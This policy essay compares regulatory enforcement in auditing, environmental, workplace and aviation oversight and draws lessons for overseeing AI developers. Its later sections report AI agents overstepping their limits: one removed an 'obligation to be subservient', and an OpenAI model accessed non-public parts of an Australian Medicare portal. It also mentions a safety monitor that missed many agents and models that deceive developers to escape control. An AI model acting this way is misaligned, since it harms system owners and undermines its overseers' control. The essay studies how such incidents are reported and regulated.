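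Actual fines are much smaller than that. The PCAOB completed 33 enforcement actions over audits in 2025, with penalties totalling $17.6 million, or about $530,000 each on average, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Most deficiencies lead to no fine. Yet Ernst & Young says it spent $1 billion on technology and staff to improve its audits. Fines alone can't explain spending on that scale. The firm may have worried about its reputation or lawsuits, or wanted the technology anyway.

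In 2024 the PCAOB made it easier to penalise individuals who contribute to their firm's violations, by requiring proof only of negligence rather than recklessness. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, objected that the change would add only two or three cases a year, while auditors would become too cautious and might leave the profession or refuse jobs in quality control. If she is right, heavier personal penalties could drive away the people most needed for careful auditing.

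### How close is this to vigilant pay?

The American system resembles vigilant pay in that auditors earn nothing extra for finding violations and can suffer for missing them. But nobody takes back an auditor's fee when she misses one, and the client who paid it can hire her again. The closest thing to vigilant pay is probably the effect of a bad inspection on her salary, which her own firm sets.

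The PCAOB penalises auditors for doing too little work to support their opinions, whereas vigilant pay depends on whether the auditor missed a violation. None of the deficiencies in DeFond and Lennox's study of internal controls was a failure to report an existing weakness. Judging the work avoids the complacency in Bova and colleagues' model, because an inspector can criticise a careless audit even if the company's accounts are perfect.

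The disadvantage is that an auditor can follow every required procedure and still miss a fraud. Gujarat's backcheckers measured the pollution again, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors mostly read the auditor's records. The inspectors also select most audits for inspection because of their apparent risk, so the share with deficiencies is weak evidence about the average audit. They can judge whether an auditor did enough only because accounting has detailed standards. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes mandatory audits of AI under similar government oversight, which would first need detailed standards for AI audits.

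### The inspectors under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Enforcement fell sharply when the PCAOB's chair left in July 2025. The PCAOB brought 28 of that year's 33 actions over audits, and imposed more than 98% of the penalties, before she left.

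Logothetis spent 40 years at Ernst & Young before he became chair of the PCAOB in February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* (2026). He wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to test whether that system works. This is a reasonable lesson to draw from Andersen. But in June the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports.

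Other changes in 2026 were mixed. In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In November it created five specialist enforcement units, described in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026).

Meanwhile, inspection results have become remarkably good. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures for the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies:

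| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's combined rate to 14–17%, not 8%. The previous year's inspection reports all had the same date, but the new ones were dated over a span of nine weeks. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits this is speculation. He also asks whether officials who used to work at Ernst & Young stayed out of decisions about the firm.

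There is also evidence of real improvement. In September 2025, before the new board arrived, the PCAOB's acting chair said that early results showed fewer deficiencies (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*). BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, although they have less political influence than the Big Four. But the acting chair did not give figures for how much deficiencies had fallen, so the new board could still have softened the final reports.

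Draft reports would help settle the question, but the law requires the PCAOB to keep them confidential. Kramer points out that audit firms may show their drafts to the directors who hire them, and that Congress could probably demand to see the drafts.

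## Do companies comply better when inspectors punish or when they help?

An auditor's report changes a company's behaviour only if someone acts on it. In Gujarat, more honest audits reduced pollution mostly at plants that risked closure or the loss of their utilities. Regulators have long disagreed about how to respond to a bad finding. Some prefer coercive enforcement, which means fixed penalties for violations, while others prefer cooperative enforcement, which means giving companies advice, flexibility and time to fix them.

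### Why companies obey the law

Supporters of deterrence assume that a company obeys a rule when breaking it would leave the company worse off than obeying it. Rechtschaffen (2000), in *Competing Visions*, counts fines, lawsuits, a damaged reputation and closer scrutiny among the harms to the company. He adds that penalties deter a company only if it expects them to come quickly and reliably.

Supporters of cooperation assume that most companies want to obey the law and often break it by accident. Advice can fix accidental violations, while fines make employees resentful and less willing to tell inspectors about later ones.

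In the 1990s many American states wanted to help companies comply, while the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured penalties. The head of Delaware's environmental department complained that rigid enforcement had made companies afraid of regulators, so they withheld critical information. States offered workshops, technical visits and plain-English guides to the rules, but they also inspected less. According to very rough EPA figures, state inspections under the main hazardous waste law fell by half between 1996 and 1998. In New Mexico, over a third of major air polluters had gone seven years without an inspection. Rechtschaffen found little evidence on whether the states' assistance programmes worked, and better evidence that compliance suffers without meaningful penalties.

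Cooperation has another advantage, which does not depend on companies' good intentions. General rules fit some plants badly, and an inspector who enforces all of them may miss a worse danger that the rules don't mention. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a California manufacturer whose local agency let it switch to a thicker oil instead of installing the pollution scrubber the law required. The new oil reduced emissions more than the scrubber would have and saved the company millions of dollars. This argument is strongest where rules are new or crude, as they are for advanced AI.

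### Scholz's repeated game

Flexibility also gives companies a chance to cheat. Scholz illustrates the problem with the figures below, which show what a company pays each year and how much pollution the agency prevents. He based two of the outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual conflict, on California cases and made up the other two.

| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
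| Company complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Either side can exploit the other's cooperation. A company can promise a clever alternative to the scrubber and then exaggerate how well it works, while a strict agency can let the company pay for the alternative and then demand the scrubber as well.

If the company and the agency met only once, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. The company would save $1 million by evading, and the agency would prevent another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other did. So the company would evade and the agency would be strict, which would cost $3 million and prevent 75 tons, although cooperation would have cost $2 million and prevented 100 tons.

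But inspectors and companies usually meet again. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, the agency cooperates at first and then treats the company each year according to how it behaved the year before. A company that evades saves $1 million this year, but to regain the agency's trust it must comply next year under strict enforcement, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion therefore doesn't pay if the company values next year's money at more than half of this year's. A company that urgently needs cash, or expects to win a race to market before the agency can respond, may not value it that highly.

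This calculation assumes that the agency always discovers evasion. Suppose it sometimes fails to, and the company values $1 next year at 90 cents today. If the agency responds to evasion with one year of strict enforcement, it must discover at least 56% of evasion to make compliance worthwhile (1 ÷ (2 × 0.9)). If it never cooperates again, 11% is enough, because the company would face an extra $1 million a year in costs indefinitely, worth $9 million today. An unforgiving agency can deter evasion with much weaker detection, but a single mistake would end cooperation for good. Scholz recommends a strategy that is both vengeful and forgiving, which requires good detection with the payoffs above.

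The agency also has to resist the temptation to punish companies that have cooperated. Scholz warns that after a well-publicised disaster, public pressure may push it to crack down on them along with all the others. Companies that expect this have less reason to be open beforehand.

### Persuade first, then escalate

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, built on Scholz's work but doubted that companies have only one motive. In their view, most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, while some obey only when it pays. The same executive may care about profit in one meeting and about doing the right thing in another. Calculating companies will exploit an inspector who relies entirely on persuasion, but an inspector who relies mostly on punishment will lose the goodwill of responsible ones. Punishment is also expensive, and they write that a very punitive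 mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company keeps refusing to comply. This "enforcement pyramid" is wide at the bottom because persuasion should settle most cases. For the AI developer whose monitor missed a third of its agents, the steps might be a conversation, a formal warning with a deadline, a fine and finally an order to hold back its next model. They expect persuasion to work better when the regulator has severe penalties in reserve, and they call such a regulator a "benign big gun".

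A regulator could also reward good behaviour, but Braithwaite argues in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that punishment is more useful. He says companies respond well to rewards in competitive markets but tend to game the rewards that regulators offer.

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement, though its influence doesn't show that it works. Some of the best evidence that escalation works comes from the American Clean Air Act. The EPA classes some plants as "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines until they fix their problems. An early version of a study by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describes a large Texas oil refinery that received this status in 2011 after a leak from a wrongly closed valve. The refinery had another small release the next year, similar to earlier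 ones, and regulators doubled the fine. It left the list in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

The published version, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if repeat offenders faced no extra penalties and total fines stayed the same. Preventing that increase would require fines 519% higher. These figures come from a simulation based on estimates of how burdensome plants find fines, investments and high priority status. But the estimates draw on more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of plants, and the effect is very large. According to the early version, making penalties escalate more steeply would achieve little more.

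The study supports the upper part of the pyramid better than the lower part. It shows that saving heavy penalties for repeat offenders can reduce pollution at a given level of fines. It does not test whether inspectors should start with friendly advice.

### Friendly relations at chemical plants

In *Coercive vs. Cooperative Enforcement* (2015), Earnhart and Glicksman looked for effects of friendliness itself. They surveyed American chemical plants about their relations with the officials who regulated their wastewater between 1999 and 2001. Of 1,003 plants, 267 completed most of the survey and 215 gave enough information for the full analysis.

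The researchers scored each plant from 0 to 7, with a point for each sign of cooperation. For example, a plant got a point if it called the relationship generally cooperative, said the regulator always treated it fairly, usually dealt with the same official, or had not asked an elected politician for help. They then compared the scores with how often each plant audited its own compliance with wastewater limits. The typical plant did so once a year, while some did it weekly and others never.

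In the researchers' preferred estimates, each extra point was associated with about 24% more self-audits. Recent federal inspections were associated with fewer self-audits, perhaps because plants found federal inspectors heavy-handed. But these inspections were rare, at about one a year for every 24 plants.

Self-audits measure effort rather than results. A plant could audit itself every month and still pollute, although Earnhart and Glicksman cite research that found better compliance with discharge limits at plants that audited more. The survey also provides little evidence about harsh enforcement, because it mainly compares friendly relationships with very friendly ones. 97% of the plants described their relations with regulators as generally cooperative, and only 2% scored 3 or less.

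It is also hard to tell whether friendly treatment makes companies behave better or good behaviour makes inspectors friendlier. Inspectors often know which companies they can trust. Scholz, for example, cites research on British factory inspectors, who routinely classed companies as cooperative or uncooperative. Suppose 80 well-run plants do four self-audits a year however inspectors treat them, and 20 badly run plants do one, or two if fined. If inspectors help the well-run plants and fine the others, a survey will show four audits a year at the plants they helped and two at the plants they fined. Help will seem to work twice as well as fines, even though it had no effect and the fines doubled audits at the badly run plants.

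Earnhart and Glicksman tested for this problem and did not find it. Their tests used factors that influence the relationship but should not directly affect self-audits, such as how long the state had run its own permit programme. However, a sample of 215 plants may be too small to reveal a moderate bias. The information about the relationship and the number of audits also came from the same survey, and a manager who is proud of her plant may describe both favourably.

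The results for particular signs of cooperation are less consistent. In the preferred estimates, plants that were always likely to let inspectors in unannounced did not clearly audit more than others. In another 2015 paper on the same question, *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement*, Earnhart and Glicksman found more self-audits at plants with stable, good relations with their regulators, but fewer at plants that considered their treatment completely fair. Perhaps some plants call a regulator fair because it requires little of them.

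Older studies of compliance itself tend to find that coercion works better. Earnhart and Glicksman describe one by Harrison, who found that pulp and paper mills broke water pollution rules more often in Canada, where regulators mostly cooperated, than in the United States. They also cite Burby, who found that the American states best at controlling urban soil erosion tended to use highly coercive methods. These comparisons are also imperfect, because countries and states differ in many other ways. For example, a state whose voters care about clean water may have both stricter inspectors and more careful companies.

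The effect of cooperation may also depend on the kind of rule. Burby and Paterson, also cited by Earnhart and Glicksman, found that cooperation improved compliance much more when rules set a result to achieve than when they specified the equipment or method. This makes sense because advice is more useful to a company that has to find its own solution. For AI developers, cooperation would probably improve compliance more under rules that require adequate safeguards without defining them than under rules that require a particular test.

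Earnhart later reached a less favourable conclusion about cooperation. In *Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management* (2018), Raff and Earnhart found that federal inspections and fines improved companies' environmental management less where enforcement was more cooperative. They concluded that cooperation was less effective overall than coercion.

Both results can be true. Plants on good terms with their regulator may do more self-audits on average and still respond less to a fine. That would be a problem for Scholz and for Ayres and Braithwaite, whose theories rely on the threat of punishment to keep companies cooperating. A company used to friendly treatment might dismiss a fine as an exception, while one used to strict treatment would see it as a warning.

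### Inspecting workplaces at random

Studies of inspectors' styles can be biased because inspectors may treat the companies they trust differently. Choosing companies at random avoids much of this bias. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals were 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or companies' chances of survival.

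A US Department of Labor review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rated the study's evidence as moderate rather than strong. The researchers did not have the list from which officials had drawn the random sample, so they chose comparison workplaces themselves, matching them by industry and region. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

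Stronger evidence comes from a federal programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery from 2001 to 2010 to choose which of many dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 of them. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 3% at workplaces the lottery selected, or by about 4% at those inspectors visited. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and its result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

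The published study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger estimate of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The planned analysis may have understated the effect, because about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway. But planning an analysis in advance leaves researchers less room to choose a favourable method. Inspections look worthwhile even on the lower estimate, since each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented.

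These studies measure harm to workers, which matters more than self-audits. They show that inspections can reduce that harm, but not whether the reduction comes from fear of penalties or from the inspectors' advice. An inspector who points out an unguarded blade may prevent an injury whether or not she also fines the employer. A direct test would be to randomly assign companies strict or friendly inspectors.

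### More inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections assigned at random did much less in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants. The plants complied only slightly more with pollution limits.

The researchers think the extra inspections, which were random, went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. In the researchers' model, inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though officials had poor information about which plants were polluting.

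This may also explain why random inspections worked better in the United States. OSHA held its lottery among workplaces with unusually high injury rates, so each workplace it drew was likely to have something to fix. Even so, Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most. In Gujarat, the extra visits often went to plants that were unlikely to be heavily penalized, because the regulator seldom imposed heavy penalties for moderate violations.

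Random checks are still useful for testing auditors, because an auditor who can predict a check can prepare for it. The earlier experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat used them this way. An experienced inspector who can follow her suspicions seems better than random checks at catching the worst offenders. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect them all, and the inspector's judgment would matter most in choosing which systems, records and employees to examine.

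Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, warn that the discretion regulators need for targeting also exposes them to more pressure from interest groups. Governments could reduce this risk by letting inspectors choose where to look but setting the consequences of their findings in advance.

### Can a regulator escalate against a powerful company?

Escalation works only if the regulator would rather enforce the rules strictly than let a company cheat. The agency in Scholz's example would, because strict enforcement against an evasive company prevents 75 tons of pollution and cooperation prevents only 50. But if the company's lawyers tie up inspectors who would otherwise have prevented 30 tons elsewhere, strict enforcement prevents only 45 tons on balance, and the agency does better to give in. A company that knows this can go on cheating. A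 company's political allies can have the same effect by threatening the agency's budget.

An agency weakens deterrence as much by ignoring violations it finds as by missing them. If it discovers 60% of evasion but acts on only half of those cases, a company that evades faces a 30% chance of punishment. In the example above, one year of strict enforcement deterred the company only if that chance was at least 56%.

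An agency that oversees many companies may still choose a costly fight with one of them, because the others are watching. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, thought that about 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would always disobey, and the other 75% would obey as long as the government's threat to punish the 5% was convincing. Scholz uses this estimate to explain why deterring a minority matters to everyone else. But in an industry with only a few large companies, the government may have no minor offender to make an example of, and the company that most needs punishing may also have the most influence.

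A regulator's threats are also less believable if its only serious penalty is too drastic to use. As with the Big Four accounting firms, a government would probably hesitate to shut down a leading AI developer, especially one that its own agencies rely on. This is a good reason to have a range of penalties, as Ayres and Braithwaite insist. Smaller penalties are easier to impose, but they still have to matter to the company. A $5 million fine means little to a developer that earns billions, but a month's delay to its next model could cost it far more without putting it out of business.

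The Texas refinery case shows that escalation can work against a large company. However, the EPA had long-established powers, could measure violations and routinely imposed higher fines. A new AI regulator would have to use its harsher penalties for the first time against companies that can easily afford to challenge them in court.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that business is not too powerful to regulate, because companies also have to contend with unions, consumer organisations and environmental groups. They want governments to include such groups in negotiations between regulators and companies. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, complains that later writers kept the pyramid and neglected these political questions. A group included in the negotiations could object publicly if a regulator kept advising a company that had ignored its advice three times,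 but the group would need to see what the auditors had found.

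## Does leniency bring hidden errors to light?

An overseer that punishes every violation gives companies a reason to hide the ones it hasn't found. It may learn of more violations by being lenient with companies that report their own. For about fifty years, American aviation authorities have waived penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report, and since 1995 the EPA has reduced fines for polluters that disclose their violations.

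### The price of a confession

A regulator can reward confession without weakening deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company that breaks a rule faces a 10% chance of a fine of 100, so the violation costs it 10 on average. If the regulator accepts 9.9 from anyone who confesses, violators save a little on average by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so a company that would gain 8 from it is still deterred, while one that would gain 12 is not.

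When violators confess, the regulator needs fewer inspections. Say it oversees 1,000 companies, of which 200 break the rule, and inspects 100 at random. If all 200 confess, it needs only 80 inspections to keep the chance of inspection at 10% for the other 800. It also learns of all 200 violations instead of about 20. The second advantage in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis is that violators pay a small, certain sum instead of risking a large one. Avoiding that risk probably matters more to a pilot who could lose her licence than to a company with billions in the bank.

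The discount can be too generous. If confessing carried no fine, the company that stood to gain 8 would break the rule, confess and keep the 8. The regulator also has to keep up its inspections, even when every violator has confessed and there is nothing left to find. If it cut its inspections to 5%, a violator that stayed silent would pay 5 on average, and none would pay 9.9 to confess.

### Companies that would rather not look

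Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but companies often don't. The Coors Brewing Company discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case to show how a company that looks for its own faults creates evidence against itself.

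Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example of a leak that does $100,000 of damage and would cost $60,000 to repair. The regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the violation if the company has investigated it, since investigations leave documents behind and can prompt employees to talk, and a 15% chance otherwise. With a fine of $333,000, a company that knows about the leak expects to pay $100,000 if it leaves it alone, so it makes the repair. A company that hasn't looked expects to pay only $50,000 if there is a leak, which is less than the repair would cost, so it does better not to look, even if looking is free.

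Doubling the fine for companies that never investigated would solve the problem, but a regulator can seldom see how hard a company has looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on clues:

- **How the violation came to light.** An incriminating internal document suggests that the company investigated. In their example, the fine should be eight times the harm when there was no such document and one and a third times when there was. (The text says "one-third", but the sums work only with one and a third.)
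- **Whether the company disclosed it.** A lower fine for disclosure rewards companies that investigate, because they must find a violation before they can report it.
- **Whether the company would have fixed it.** A regulator could add a penalty for violations so cheap to repair that any company that knew about them would have done so. This punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes knowledge.

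Disclosure is the clue that real programmes use most, but Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might confess to lesser violations in the hope that inspectors won't investigate its worst ones.

The problem applies to AI developers. In the earlier example, the engineers knew their monitor missed a third of the company's AI agents. If the developer had never measured the monitor's coverage, it would have had nothing to hide and less reason to fear a fine, but its agents would have been no safer.

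### How aviation forgives mistakes

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

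The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from 1976. The FAA chose NASA because NASA had no role in enforcement. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can send NASA a report about anything that worried them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts remove details that could identify the reporter, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals. The reporter gets back a dated strip from the form as proof of filing.

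She may need the strip if the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that she is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

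Immunity might make a pilot slightly less careful, but it does not allow her to break rules on purpose, as confession without punishment could.

Airlines and charter operators also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, under agreements with the FAA and often with a union. Employees report safety problems to their employer, and a committee representing the parties decides how to respond. The committee usually prefers training to punishment, but it rejects reports involving deliberate recklessness, crime, drug or alcohol use, or falsification.

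Leniency has brought in reports, or at least has not kept them away. The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, for a total of over 2.3 million. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA says the reports helped shape a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments.

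It is much harder to say whether accidents fell because of the reports. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* notes that accidents have declined over 20 years while flight hours have grown, but aircraft and training also improved over that period. Pilots throughout the country could use ASRS from the start, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. The traceable repairs are good evidence that the system removes hazards, and at least one of those hazards would very probably have killed someone.

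The number of reports doesn't show whether leniency brings hidden errors to light. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, presumably because the pandemic grounded many flights. NASA warns that near-collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know more about the reporting system. When reports from charter operators declined in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation said that safety might have improved or that employees might have stopped taking part, according to AINonline (2025). In its annual overview, however, the foundation treated the decline as an encouraging sign and promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

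### How the EPA forgives polluters

ASRS protects individuals, whereas the EPA's Audit Policy rewards companies. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and usually repairs it within 60 can avoid all of the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. If it meets every other condition but did not find the violation systematically, that part is cut by 75%. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so a company that confesses need not profit from the violation. The agency also promises not to ask routinely for companies' internal audit reports, which eases the problem that Coors faced.

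The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm and those that the EPA would probably have found anyway. These exclusions protect deterrence, but they also leave companies with the least reason to disclose the violations that the public would most want to know about. Pfaff and Sanchirico's follow-up, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the policy encouraged companies to look for violations and disclose them, but the violations they disclosed were minor compared with those the EPA found in its own inspections.

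*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators took disclosure as a sign of good faith and shifted their attention to other companies, which the results suggest was reasonable. However, the improvement may not have been general. An earlier working paper by Toffel and Short, with nearly the same title, found fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of a reduction at those with a history of problems.

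A company that is about to clean up may also be more willing to confess. The studies are therefore better evidence that confession is a sign of a responsible company than that it makes a company responsible. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors may not need to know whether confession has that effect.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's Audit Policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Their later work on air pollution found that companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. General scrutiny seems to encourage sincere confessions, while a threat aimed at one company may only get it to say what regulators want to hear. The EPA uses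 self-disclosure alongside inspections rather than in place of them. In fiscal 2025 it handled 538 disclosures and audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, and conducted more than 14,000 inspections and other checks, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*.

### What AI developers have to report

AI developers now have duties to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rules differ from the older schemes mainly in what a reporter gains:

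| Scheme | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | 10 days after the violation, or after the reporter knew or should have known of it | No fine or suspension for honest mistakes |
| EPA Audit Policy | The EPA | 21 days after discovery | Up to 100% off the part of the fine based on seriousness |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No set reduction |
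| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | No set reduction |

California fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, rather than reducing penalties for those that do. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, this can work as well as leniency, provided that someone might discover the failure. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a developer that doesn't report would pay at most $100,000 per violation on average, which is trivial compared with the embarrassment of a serious incident.

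SB 53 also covers few incidents. It applies to deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights; to catastrophic harm; and to models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's website and hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it to California.

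An aviation-style scheme would instead let individual engineers report their own mistakes to a neutral body in exchange for protection from blame, rather than the money a whistleblower award offers. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed report about an unusual model could easily identify the developer and perhaps the team responsible.

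### OpenAI's nineteen cases and the Medicare portal

OpenAI has published more than these duties seem to require. In September 2026 it released six reports of misbehaving agents under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process the company was also introducing for staff to report safety issues internally. By October 16 the total had reached 19. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

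OpenAI had handled another incident badly. On June 18, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on September 10 in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

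The two sides disagree about what the model did. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, while Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) also reports that neither side has found evidence that the model saw patients' records.

OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, so about 58 of the 84 days passed before the company noticed and about 26 more before it told Australia. It wanted to finish investigating first, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. To avoid such delays, the EU code calls for a prompt initial report and fuller ones later. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have brought the disclosure forward by about three weeks, if it applied to a research model's activity in Australia,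 which is doubtful. But a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the first two months. A rule like the FAA's, which also counts from when a pilot should have known, would give a developer more reason to check its logs promptly.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would have directed the report to Australia. Services Australia was also slow to act on the email. It read the message the day after it was sent, but took until September 15 to tell the country's cyber-intelligence agency and until September 22 to contact OpenAI for details. A designated contact who expected such reports might have saved more time than a stricter deadline for the company.

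OpenAI found the access only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident in July. Australia then began investigating whether the access had broken the law, so OpenAI, like Coors, faced a government inquiry after looking for its own problems. Albanese's complaint about the delay was fair, and forgiving the delay would have removed a reason to hurry. Still, another developer could conclude that it is safer not to search its old logs, especially since the Australian government had apparently noticed nothing for almost three months. Developers would have more reason to search if penalties were reduced for intrusions they find and report within days, and much heavier for those that outsiders find.

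Nineteen published cases may make OpenAI look more dangerous than a developer that has published none, even if the other developer has had more incidents and searched less hard for them. It is also hard to know how complete the list is. The two critical cases suggest that OpenAI discloses more than trivial incidents, but the company decides what to publish and how to rate it. An auditor with access to its logs could check a random sample of agents' activity for serious incidents missing from the list.

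## Do inspectors who work inside a company stay independent?

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked inside the companies they oversee for decades, and some evaluators of AI developers began doing so in 2026. In aviation, Boeing's own employees certify parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf. Before the worst failures under these arrangements, someone close to the company had usually seen warning signs, but either didn't realise how serious they were or didn't make the company act.

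### Examiners with desks inside banks

Examiners from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, have long had offices inside the largest banks. They can demand almost any record, question staff and read the reports that managers and directors receive. A bank can't turn an examiner away or pick a different one.

Her power to give orders is more limited. She and her colleagues rate the bank on matters such as its capital, its management and its ability to meet depositors' withdrawals. They can direct the bank to fix a weakness by issuing a "matter requiring attention", but more senior officials must approve fines, binding orders and the removal of executives. Almost all of this is confidential, so an examiner whose superiors overrule her can't appeal to the public.

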